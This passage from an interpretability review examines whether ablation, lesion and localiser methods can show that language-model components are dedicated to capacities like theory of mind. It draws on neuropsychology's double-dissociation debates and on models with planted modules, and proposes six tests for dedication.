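### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, with minor changes, an early Atari games console. Another team had used microscope photographs to work out how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate the chip running its original games. Jonas and Kording disabled the simulated transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

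Disabling the transistors one at a time had no effect for 1,565 of them, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped one or two games for the other 385. Some of those 385 stopped only one game, so a researcher could mistakenly conclude that a transistor was dedicated to Donkey Kong.

This would be wrong because the chip has no part for any particular game. It carries out simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, and each game is a long list of them. The chip stores a number as eight binary digits, worth 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Suppose that, during addition, one transistor passes the carry from the 64s to the 128s. Without it, 64 + 64 gives 0 instead of 128, but 64 + 32 still gives 96. If Donkey Kong is the only game that uses this carry while it starts, it will be the only game that fails when the transistor is removed.

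The lesion result would be accurate but would not generalise. A fourth game that needed the same carry would also fail. Space Invaders might fail too, a minute into play, since Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game.

They suggest that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. For the invented transistor, a few very short programs would be enough:

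| Program | Without the transistor | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the number 64 | Works | The chip can still run programs |
| 64 + 32 | Works | The chip can still add |
| 64 + 64 | Gives 0 | This carry fails |
| 100 + 50 | Gives 22 | Other sums that need the carry fail too |

These programs differ by one operation rather than the thousands that separate two games. A benchmark of false-belief stories is more like a game, because each question requires several abilities at once.

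Jonas and Kording had similar trouble with other methods. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the chip's design shows that they have no direct role in setting it. They probably responded to differences between stages of the game, much as a unit in a language model might respond to names instead of beliefs. Jonas and Kording had more success when they analyzed the whole chip's activity and found patterns that closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, both real parts of how the chip works.

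The experiment is a little unfair as a test of localisation, because Jonas and Kording wanted to explain how the chip computes, which is much more than finding which part does what. They accept that disabling something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of functions. Studies of language models usually disable hundreds or thousands of units, which may be a more suitable scale. However, the processor has much less redundancy than a brain, which should make lesions easier to interpret.

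Lesion studies can also miss modules that do exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules. For example, a lamp and a fan might share a battery. The battery is a separate part, but removing it stops both devices, so a search for damage that stops only one device would miss it.

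### A double dissociation without matching modules

People with deep dyslexia misread words as others with related meanings, such as "forest" as "tree". Two patients with this disorder show a double dissociation, in which one reads concrete words better than abstract ones and the other does the reverse. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced the same double dissociation by damaging a network that had no separate modules for the two kinds of word. Separate modules in the brain are a natural explanation for the patients' difference, but the double dissociation alone doesn't establish that they exist.

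The network had layers for spelling, meaning and pronunciation. Forward connections carried signals from a word's spelling to its meaning. Recurrent connections ran from the meaning units to a group of "clean-up" units and back, and pulled an approximate meaning towards the exact meaning of a known word. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

The only built-in difference between the concrete and abstract words was that the concrete words had more features of meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that, because of these extra features, the network made better use of its recurrent connections and depended less on its forward ones when processing concrete words. Damage to the forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete ones.

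For example, suppose the network reads a word correctly if the two pathways together supply at least 7.5 points of evidence for its meaning.

| Damage | Abstract word: forward + recurrent | Concrete word: forward + recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 + 2 = 10, correct | 4 + 6 = 10, correct |
| Half the forward signal | 4 + 2 = 6, wrong | 2 + 6 = 8, correct |
| Half the recurrent signal | 8 + 1 = 9, correct | 4 + 3 = 7, wrong |
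| All the forward signal | 0 + 2 = 2, wrong | 0 + 6 = 6, wrong |

The two middle rows show a perfect double dissociation, even though both pathways contribute to every word. The last row shows that heavier damage can reveal that the pathways are shared. Researchers who find a selective loss after disabling 1% of a model's units should therefore also try disabling 2% and 5%, although very heavy damage would impair every capacity in any network.

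In Plaut's network, the site of the damage predicted the type of deficit only on average. Random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. This matters for neuropsychology, where a single patient with the opposite profile can be the only evidence for a second module.

One reply is that the double dissociation did reveal a real division in the network, because the forward and recurrent connections do different jobs. Some modellers also hold that genuine double dissociations don't arise in fully distributed networks, where no part has a distinct role. Plaut's result is compatible with that claim, since his network had two distinct pathways, but it shows that a double dissociation between two kinds of word doesn't imply a module for each kind. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) were also optimistic that damage would still reveal something about networks with blurred boundaries,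 and discussed two such models of spelling.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose disabling 100 random units lowers a network's score by 30 points on each of two tasks, on average, and the difference between the two drops has a standard deviation of 5 points across random sets. Among 2,000 random sets, about five will show a difference of more than 15 points, some in each direction. Someone who reported only the most lopsided set in each direction would appear to have found a double dissociation, even though the network has only one mechanism.

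Testing the same sets on new questions might not expose the mistake, because the difference may really depend on which units are in the set. It is safer to choose the units before looking at the effects of any damage, then check whether the difference between the two losses caused by damaging them is unusual compared with the differences for many random sets. The studies of social reasoning mostly compared losses on one task at a time.

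The problem should shrink in larger networks if many units contribute about equally. The relative variation between random sets of 1,000 units would then be a tenth of that between sets of 10. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* describes the effects of damage to small networks trained on two tasks, and raises this question of scale. In language models, though, a few neurons matter far more than the rest, so even large random sets can differ a lot.

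### Circuits planted in transformers

A chip is very different from a language model, so researchers have also built transformers with known circuits. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so its users know which attention head or feed-forward layer carries out each step. Because compiled weights don't resemble trained ones, InterpBench trains transformers to follow a chosen circuit while keeping the other components from affecting the output.

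With a planted circuit $C$, one can score a method's proposed circuit $\hat{C}$ directly:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap \hat{C}|}{|\hat{C}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap \hat{C}|}{|C|}$$

Suppose the planted circuit has 20 edges and the method proposes 25, of which 15 are right. The method's precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. In an ordinary model nobody can compute either number, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as faithfulness, which can be high even when recall is poor.

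A method that fails on planted circuits probably won't do better on ordinary models. Success is harder to interpret, because a planted circuit usually follows one clean algorithm, while a trained model may combine several partial ones. Finding a planted circuit for copying a name also doesn't show whether the method could find one for a capacity as broad as theory of mind.

### Separation that nobody designed

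Training can also divide a network into specialised parts that nobody designed. In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on both faces and objects. According to Han and colleagues, the networks split into two subnetworks, one specialised for each task. Dobs and colleagues also found separation, to varying degrees, for other visual categories.

This shows that training a network on two tasks can be enough to make it separate them, as also happened in some of the small recurrent networks trained on many tasks. The basis for the separation is still unclear. The network could divide by kind of judgement as well as by subject, because recognising a face means telling apart individuals that look much alike, while recognising an object usually means naming its category. To test these explanations, one could train a network to identify individual people and individual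 dogs, and to sort pictures of both into broad categories.

### Experts with assigned roles

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assigned the roles themselves. They copied every block of a pretrained language model four times and called the copies the language, logic, social and world experts. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one of the four. The training had three stages:

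1. They trained the experts on 3,055 examples with worked answers. GPT-4o had labelled each sentence of the answers with one of the four experts, and the sentence's tokens went to that expert.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general instructions, with nothing to keep the experts in their roles.

About a thousand of the first examples were social, including 328 theory-of-mind questions and material on irony, metaphor, deceit, emotions and everyday social situations. The social expert's role is therefore much broader than reasoning about beliefs.

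The division remained after the third stage. The router still sent social text mainly to the social expert, and its probability of doing so correlated with people's ratings of how much a sentence was about mental states (r = 0.7). In the early layers, the router sent most tokens to the language expert regardless of topic, although the training hadn't required this.

Disabling the language expert greatly reduced performance on most benchmarks. Disabling the logic expert caused large losses in mathematics, while disabling the social expert slightly improved mathematics scores. Some of this follows from the design, because if the router sends most of a sum to the logic expert, disabling that expert sends the sum to other experts that were trained on little arithmetic.

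The evidence that the model needs its social expert for social reasoning is much weaker. The main benchmarks cover mathematics, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning problems, but none tests theory of mind. In a few sample conversations, the model became more analytical and less empathetic without the social expert, but a change of tone doesn't show that it became worse at inferring beliefs. A simple test with false-belief questions would have been very useful.

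The researchers also used the experts to test the localisers from *The LLM Language Network*, an earlier study by four of them. Each localiser ranked all the units, and they checked which experts contained the top 10%.

| Localiser | Stimuli per condition | Where the selected units were |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 240 | Mostly the language expert in early layers and the world expert in later ones |
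| Hard against easy arithmetic | 100 | Mostly the logic expert |
| Theory of mind | 10 | Only weakly concentrated in the social expert, though more so in the larger model |

The theory-of-mind localiser therefore did worst, and it is the one that produced the conflicting results on social reasoning. The team suggest that ten pairs of stories may be too few, or that a model must become good at theory of mind before a localiser can find it. Another possibility is that the model works out beliefs about moved objects with its logic or world expert, in which case a good localiser should select that expert rather than the social one. Disabling each expert and testing the model on false beliefs would show which explanation is right.

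Assigning roles didn't always work in a more conventional design, where the four experts shared one attention layer and had separate feed-forward layers. With the same training, a model with 1 billion parameters specialised as intended but models with 1.7 and 3 billion did not, so labelled examples alone were evidently not enough to produce separate parts.

Separation didn't clearly improve performance either. On a set of mathematical word problems, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 57.2%, compared with 51.6% for a version with four experts but no assigned roles and 58.0% for an undivided model trained on the same data. The undivided model scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks, although several of the differences were within the margin of error. This is weak evidence against the idea that models develop separate parts because separation makes them better. But each expert trains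 on only some of the tokens, which could hide a benefit of separation.

### Confining what the weights learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of an ordinary network learn from which examples. During training, the gradient is the signal that tells each weight how to change. Their method multiplies this signal by a mask that depends on the example:

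$$\tilde{g}_i(z) = m_i(z)\, g_i(z)$$

Here $g_i(z)$ is the gradient for neuron $i$ on example $z$, and $m_i(z)$ is the mask. The weights that feed the neuron learn from the example as usual if the mask is 1, and not at all if it is 0. Suppose two neurons have gradients of 0.6 and 0.2 on the word "virus", and the mask is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The signals become 0.6 and 0, so only the first neuron learns from the word. The mask doesn't change the network's activity, so both neurons still take part in the prediction.

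In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and confined learning from the word "California" to a single entry of the running sum in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was most closely aligned with "California", but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked high, although the researchers had not masked any gradients for those words. The name "the California unit" is therefore too narrow, even though the researchers chose the entry and the word it was meant to learn.

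Cloud and colleagues call this spread absorption. They propose that the chosen part first learns features from the labelled examples. Those features then help to predict related, unlabelled text, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and doesn't learn the same features.

Researchers tested whether giving a model dedicated neurons could help to remove an ability. They trained a small model on children's stories, with extra neurons for stories that mentioned forests or trees, then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did, but it also worsened performance on other stories. A rival method with separate experts for the two kinds of story failed unless every forest story was labelled. Only one of its experts was active on any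 story, so the forest expert could not learn anything from unlabelled stories.

### A planted part that looks unspecific

A larger experiment is a warning about ablation. In a model with 700 million parameters, the team confined learning from 20 words, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 640 neurons, 80 in each of eight feed-forward layers. They then disabled those neurons, trained the model briefly on ordinary web text to repair general damage, and retrained it on two virology texts to see whether the lost knowledge came back easily.

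| Test text | Rise in loss just after ablation | Rise after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, not counting the 20 words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Immediately after the ablation, the model's performance had fallen more on ordinary text than on virology. A researcher who didn't know the model's history would have concluded that the 640 neurons weren't specific to virology. Virology was the more impaired only after the repair, when perplexity was about 20% above its original level on virology and 3% above it on ordinary text.

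One likely reason is that the neurons weren't reserved for virology. The masks kept virology words from training other neurons in those layers, but ordinary words could still train these 640. The rest of the network had also learned to work with their usual activity, so setting them to zero may have caused spoofing as well as removing ordinary knowledge. A short period of training on ordinary text could fix both problems without restoring what the model had learned about viruses.

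The same procedure could help with social reasoning. Researchers could disable the units that a localiser selects, train the model briefly on text with no people in it, and then test it on beliefs, object tracking and grammar. If only its performance on beliefs remained impaired, the units would look much more specific than they did just after the ablation. The researchers would have to repeat the steps with random sets of units, because some abilities may recover more slowly than others, and because text without people would do little to restore social reasoning, wherever the model had kept it.

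### What built-in modules prove

Built-in modules show that a transformer can keep abilities largely separate and still work well, but not that ordinary training produces such modules. The researchers had to copy blocks, label sentences or mask gradients to get them, and even then the copies in some models failed to specialise. The four experts remained stable during general training, which suggests only that training doesn't quickly break down an existing division.

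Systems whose structure is known are useful to the study of ordinary models mainly because they test the methods. The theory-of-mind localiser only weakly picked out an expert trained on social material, and a plain ablation made planted virology neurons look unspecific. Negative results on social reasoning in ordinary models are therefore weaker evidence against dedicated parts than they seem. Positive results need the same caution, because damage to Plaut's network and to the chip caused selective deficits even though neither had a part dedicated to the impaired ability.

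A fair test would use pairs of language models trained on the same text. One model in each pair would train normally, and the other would train with masks that confine learning about beliefs to chosen neurons. A second team would apply its localisers and ablations without knowing which model was which. The results on the masked models would show how often the methods find a part that is there. The normal models are a less certain control because they might develop a belief module on their own. To estimate false alarms, the researchers could train a third set of models with masks that force beliefs and object tracking to use the same neurons.

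## What should count as a dedicated component

Researchers have to decide what makes a part dedicated before they can say how often a method finds dedicated parts. Philosophers and neuropsychologists have proposed several standards, and a component can meet one but not another.

Davies traces part of the problem to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who separated two questions in 1955. Injuries to the temporal lobes impair the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber asked whether other areas also contribute to this ability (localisation) and whether the temporal lobes contribute to anything else (dedication). A capacity can have a precise location that isn't dedicated to it. Karl Lashley had reported that rats lost a habit based on brightness only after injury to one visual area, but destroying that area, or any other of equal size, also abolished their habit of running a maze.

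### Rival standards

Jerry Fodor set the strictest standard in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of his mental modules. The two that matter most here are domain specificity, meaning that a module deals with one subject matter, and informational encapsulation, meaning that it can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

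Some of the other features Fodor lists, such as automatic operation, tell us little about language models, because every part of an ordinary transformer runs on every token. Encapsulation would be more informative, but most parts would probably fail it, since any layer can read whatever earlier layers have added to the running sum. Not everyone accepts the full list. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity* notes that most, but not all, discussions treat domain specificity as central. *Modularity in Cognition* argues that critics of modules have not addressed the main reason for proposing them, functional specialisation.

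Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within a group affect one another much more than they affect other groups, so that for a short time each group behaves almost as if it were alone. The normalised cut measures something similar in a network's weights. David Marr later argued that we should expect such groups because, without them, a small improvement in one place would require compensating changes in many others (quoted in *Modular processes in mind and brain*, 2011). But near-decomposability depends only on how strongly parts interact, so a well-separated group could still serve every capacity.

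Nancy Kanwisher (2010) calls a brain region functionally specific if it takes part mainly or only in one mental process. Much of the evidence comes from brain scans, which show whether a region responds during a process but not whether the process depends on it.

Neuropsychologists such as Tim Shallice and Max Coltheart look for components that damage can impair independently. Davies compares such components to the parts of a stereo system, each of which makes a somewhat independent contribution. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) turns this idea into a definition, under which two parts of a process are modules if each can be changed without changing the other. According to *Modular processes in mind and brain*, this requirement is far weaker than Fodor's list, although domain specificity seems to imply separate modifiability.

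Carl Craver's mutual manipulability is a standard for whether a part belongs to a mechanism at all. A part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. A contrast task followed by an ablation tests roughly these two conditions.

Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse (2010) casts doubt on the search for parts dedicated to a single capacity. He argued that most brain areas take part in many tasks from different domains, and that new abilities arise largely from new combinations of existing areas. An area might still perform one small operation, but that operation would contribute to many capacities.

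To see how the standards differ, imagine a set of attention heads that tracks where things are in a story. The model needs these heads to answer questions about beliefs, physics and computer code, but not questions about grammar.

| Standard | Verdict on the tracking heads |
|---|---|
| Fodor: one subject matter, closed to outside information | Not a module |
| Simon: strong interaction inside, weak interaction outside | Depends on how much the heads exchange with other parts |
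| Kanwisher: one mental process | Specific to tracking, but not to beliefs, physics or code |
| Shallice, Coltheart and Sternberg: separately changeable | A module, if altering the heads leaves other steps unchanged |
| Craver: part and behaviour change each other | Part of the mechanism for all three kinds of question |
| Anderson: parts serve many capacities | The expected case |

The heads are not dedicated to theory of mind, because other capacities depend on them too. A team that tested only belief questions and grammar would conclude that they were.

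### When the harder task fails first

Teuber realised that if temporal injuries impair discrimination by sight but not by touch, sight may simply be more vulnerable to the same injury. In Lashley's rats, for example, damage to more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, while a simpler habit survived damage to as much as 50%.

Shallice called such a result a resource artefact. One of his examples is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This does not show that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

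The same thing could happen in a language model even if the researchers use a random control. Suppose a network has 10 strong units that each supply 3 points of a general resource, and 70 ordinary units that each supply 1 point. Questions about emotions need 40 points and questions about false beliefs need 80.

| Disabled | Points left | Emotion questions | False-belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|
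| Nothing | 100 | Right | Right |
| 10 ordinary units | 90 | Right | Right |
| 10 strong units | 70 | Right | Wrong |
| 10 strong and 40 ordinary units | 30 | Wrong | Wrong |

Removing ten random units would usually take away 12 or 13 points and leave accuracy on both kinds of question unchanged. The strong units therefore pass the comparison with random units and appear to support only false beliefs, even though every unit supplies the same resource to both tasks. Matching the tasks on accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the full network answers every question correctly.

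Even two opposite dissociations can come from a single system. Davies describes a case from Shallice in which one task withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while the other declines steadily. With invented numbers:

| Damage to the system | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 30% (patient A) | 95% | 70% |
| 60% (patient B) | 10% | 40% |

Suppose patient A does better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does better on Task II than on Task I, but A outperforms B on both tasks. B could then simply have more of the same damage. To rule this out, researchers have to show that each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks.

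### A crossed result

Suppose a team disables two sets of components in the same model and measures how many percentage points the model loses on social and physical questions.

| Disabled | Loss on social questions | Loss on physical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Set S | 20 | 4 |
| Set P | 3 | 18 |

This result passes Shallice's test. Let $p$ be the amount of a single shared resource, and let performance on each task depend on it:

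$$t_{\text{social}} = g_1(p), \qquad t_{\text{physical}} = g_2(p)$$

If having more of the resource never makes performance on either task worse, the social scores imply that disabling S left less of the resource than disabling P did. The physical scores imply the opposite, so one resource can't explain both results. The argument compares scores only within each task, so a point on social questions need not be worth the same as a point on physical ones.

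A single process can produce a double dissociation if it helps one task and hinders the other. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. Their 2003 article on the same question, *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, opened a discussion in the journal *Cortex*.

For example, a model might have one setting that controls the balance of attention between people and objects. Lowering it would reduce performance on social questions but not on physical ones, and raising it would do the reverse. Losses of 20 and 0 from one ablation and 0 and 18 from the other would fit this explanation.

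The losses of 4 and 3 are therefore useful evidence, if they are real. Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a "reversed association", in which both tasks change in the same direction between two conditions and in opposite directions between two others. The example has this pattern if we include the intact model. Disabling S lowers both scores, whereas switching from disabling S to disabling P raises the social score and lowers the physical one. Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* that no single process can produce this pattern if each task's score only rises, or only falls, as the process becomes more efficient. The attention setting doesn't explain the pattern either, because moving it away from people shouldn't make the model worse at physics.

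That condition may not hold in a neural network. Ji and colleagues found that increasing or decreasing the activity of keystone neurons caused steep losses, so some activity works best at an intermediate level. If disabling S pushes such activity too low and disabling P pushes it too high, one mechanism could produce all four losses. Researchers could check whether the two ablations move the same later activity in opposite directions. *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* (McClelland and Lupyan, 2003) makes a similar point about development, where different anomalies can produce contrasting deficits in a single system.

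Ruling out a single process doesn't show that the two processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij prove this with an example in which the second process is completely determined by the first:

$$t_1 = p_1 + p_2, \qquad p_2 = -p_1^2$$

As $p_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, performance on the first task goes from 0 to 0.25 and back to 0. If performance on the second task keeps improving as $p_1$ rises, the two performances rise together at first and then move in opposite directions, which is a reversed association. Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that only independent processes could produce one. A similar pattern could occur in a language model, where a backup may become more active as another part weakens.

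### How much the two tasks may share

The crossed result also doesn't show that social and physical reasoning use separate systems. Davies describes a case in which two modules both serve both tasks, but partial damage to one mainly impairs the first task and partial damage to the other mainly impairs the second. If the losses of 4 and 3 are real, the most direct reading of the table is that the model has the same arrangement, and needs S for both kinds of question but more for social ones.

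Chater goes further in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, arguing that two tasks can dissociate even when they share almost everything. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. Yet people digest both foods with the same system, which has small chemical differences in how it handles each. Likewise, social and physical questions might share a thousand components and each need one extra. Disabling the extra components one at a time would produce an arbitrarily extreme dissociation, but the conclusion that the tasks use different systems would be wrong about nearly all the components.

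Backups could produce the pattern even if both tasks normally use every part equally. In another of Chater's examples, a person stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. With an injured right hand, the person can still pick fruit with the left but can't write. With injured legs, the person can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. In each case, the person can still do the task that has an alternative method. Similarly, a model might normally use S as much for physical questions as for social ones, but have a backup only for the physical ones. Recording which parts become more active after the ablation, and then disabling those too, would test this.

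Chater still thinks that evidence from damage can constrain theories, and Davies explains how with a case from memory research. In the 1960s, many psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory. He could repeat six digits but could not retain new events, as one would expect if he had lost only a later stage. But another patient, KF, learned new material normally even though he could recall only the first of two digits. Shallice at first thought this was theoretically impossible. KF's case made a second route into long-term memory much more plausible, although it didn't prove that one exists.

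The theory that beliefs about moved objects depend on object tracking makes the same kind of prediction. A model that failed tracking questions but answered the matching belief questions correctly would be the equivalent of KF. One such result, if it held up, would be stronger evidence against the theory than many cases in which both abilities fail would be for it.

Researchers who study language models also don't have to make some of the assumptions behind studies of patients. Neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients had the same mental architecture before their injuries, but a researcher can disable S and P in copies of the same model. Neuropsychologists also assume that damage removes components without adding new ones. Fixed weights guarantee this in a model, though the remaining parts may behave differently.

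### Taking one task apart

Sternberg thinks comparing tasks is a poor way to find the parts of a process, because each task combines several operations. He prefers to keep the task the same and look for two manipulations that each change one part but not the other.

Research on sleep shows how the two approaches can disagree. When experimenters varied different steps of a single task, people who lacked sleep appeared to be slower at identifying what they saw, but not at choosing a response. Researchers who compared performance across many tasks concluded that sleepiness impairs all cognitive functioning. Sternberg suggests that the comparison may have misled them because every task they could measure involves perception. A part that a language model needs for reading would mislead researchers in the same way.

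For belief questions, researchers could fit one probe to where the keys are and another to whether Tom saw them move. If disabling one set of components disrupted only the record of the keys, and disabling another disrupted only the record of what Tom saw, the two steps would be separately modifiable. The swaps that Prakash and colleagues made at different depths come fairly close to this.

Sternberg also points out that a successful pair of manipulations can show that two parts are separable, but failing to find such a pair can't show that they aren't, because one may still exist. The reverse is true of dedication, since finding one other capacity that depends on a component is enough to refute the claim that it is dedicated, but no number of unaffected capacities can prove it.

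### Whether theory of mind is one capacity

All these standards assume that researchers have identified the capacity correctly. Cindy Beaudoin and colleagues, who reviewed tests for young children, divided theory of mind into seven kinds of ability, which concern beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication. A component could support one of these and not the others.

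Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the division helps predict how accurately language models answer. They labelled each theory-of-mind dataset with the kinds of ability it seemed to require and compared 128 regressions, one for every combination of the seven labels. Every regression that used at least one label predicted accuracy better than the one with none. The most useful label was percepts, which mainly set apart false-belief questions about where an object is.

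This suggests that theory of mind isn't uniform in language models, but not that the seven abilities have separate mechanisms. The result may be a resource artefact, with some kinds of question being harder than others. The team also supplied some of the labels, and many of the datasets test false beliefs, so there was less chance of finding an effect for the other kinds of question.

The category "social" is even broader. Four of the nine social tasks that Han and colleagues used concern relationships, interactions and norms, which are not among the seven kinds. The average loss within their social domain may therefore be low because the tasks draw on several abilities rather than a single capacity.

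Testing several kinds of question after the same ablation would help to name a component correctly. In the table below, each row is an invented component, and the numbers are percentage points lost.

| Beliefs | Desires | Emotions | Outdated photographs | Object tracking | What the component seems to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | Reasoning about minds in general |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Beliefs |
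| 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | Any representation that may be wrong, in a mind or on paper |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 | Keeping track of objects |

A study that tested only false beliefs would find the same loss of 20 points in every row. The second component would be dedicated to beliefs, but calling it "social" would wrongly imply that it helps with emotions. The last two components would not be social.

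### Degrees of dedication

Few components will harm only one capacity, so it makes sense to treat dedication as a matter of degree. There is no agreed scale, and the choice of scale can change which components look most dedicated. Han and colleagues divided the loss neurons caused within a domain by the loss they caused in other domains. Subtracting the second loss from the first ranks the neurons differently.

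| Neurons for | Loss within the domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 44.3 | 19.9 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | 29.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

The language neurons are by far the most specific when measured by ratio, and the social neurons tie with the physical ones. When measured by difference, the formal neurons are the most specific, and the social neurons score half as high as the physical ones. Ratios are unstable when the loss in other domains is near zero. If that loss had been 1 point for the language neurons instead of about half a point, their ratio would have been 20. Reporting both losses is better than reporting only their ratio or difference.

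Researchers also need to measure a small loss in another capacity precisely before they call that capacity spared. With 400 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score is 2 percentage points, so if the measured loss is 4 points, the true loss could plausibly be zero or 8 points. *Modular processes in mind and brain* warns against treating a non-significant effect as no effect. Researchers can instead decide in advance the largest loss they would consider negligible, then check that the true loss is very probably smaller.

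Whether a component counts as dedicated also depends on which other capacities were tested. Teuber had evidence that the temporal lobes contribute to discrimination by sight and not by touch, but none on whether they contribute to recognising patterns of sound. Suppose a component matters for one in ten of a model's other capacities. A team that tests five of them at random has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of missing every capacity the component matters for. It would need to test about 30 to bring this below 5%. Testing the capacities most likely to share the component is more efficient. For reasoning about beliefs, these are object tracking, outdated representations and equally difficult questions that don't involve people.

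Whether researchers find dedicated components can also depend on the kind of component they examine. In the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, no set of units was clearly dedicated to either of two tasks, but some subspaces were. Researchers who claim that a component is dedicated should therefore name the kind of component, the capacity and the alternatives they tested.

### Six tests

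The standards suggest six tests for a claim that a component is dedicated to a capacity:

1. Response: the component's activity distinguishes the target condition from several matched controls, on new stimuli.
2. Necessity: disabling it harms the capacity more than disabling matched sets does, and the result doesn't depend on the replacement value.
3. Sufficiency: the capacity survives when researchers keep the component and disable or corrupt the rest.
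4. Specificity: the likeliest rival capacities lose no more than an amount that the researchers chose in advance.
5. Generality: the component also matters for tasks that require the same capacity but differ in wording, format and subject.
6. Stability: other stimuli and other methods find largely the same component.

Necessity and specificity are essential by definition. Generality is also essential, because without it the part may serve only one kind of question. Sufficiency is less important for dedication, because a dedicated part may need shared parts to supply its input. Response isn't strictly required either, but it helps to show what the part does. Stability affects how much to trust the other results.

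The table applies the tests to the units from the language localiser, the units from the social localisers, and the sparse parameters that Wu and colleagues altered.

| Test | Language units | Social units | Sparse parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Passed | Passed on new stories, but the controls leave other explanations open | Does not apply, because weights are the same on every input |
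| Necessity | Passed against random units, with zeros only | Mixed: a small average effect in one study, no significant effect in another | Passed against random weights in most models with rotary encoding |
| Sufficiency | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced |
| Specificity | Not faced | Failed for object tracking; inconclusive for language | Failed: copying and general knowledge also suffered |
| Generality | Passed on three language benchmarks | Mixed: the harm extended to pragmatics, but clearly so for only two of the four story sets | Barely faced: two types of belief story |
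| Stability | Not faced | Failed: different stories select units in different layers | Not faced |

The entry for the specificity of the language units doesn't count Han and colleagues' language neurons, which did pass such a test, because those are feed-forward neurons that affect the choice of a grammatical form, whereas the localiser selects block-output units. The result can't be applied to the localiser's units until someone shows that the two sets carry out the same function.

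Han and colleagues' social neurons do somewhat better on specificity than the localisers' units, because disabling the neurons harmed other social tasks more than tasks from other domains. They still don't clearly meet the criterion, because the study didn't test object tracking as a rival explanation.
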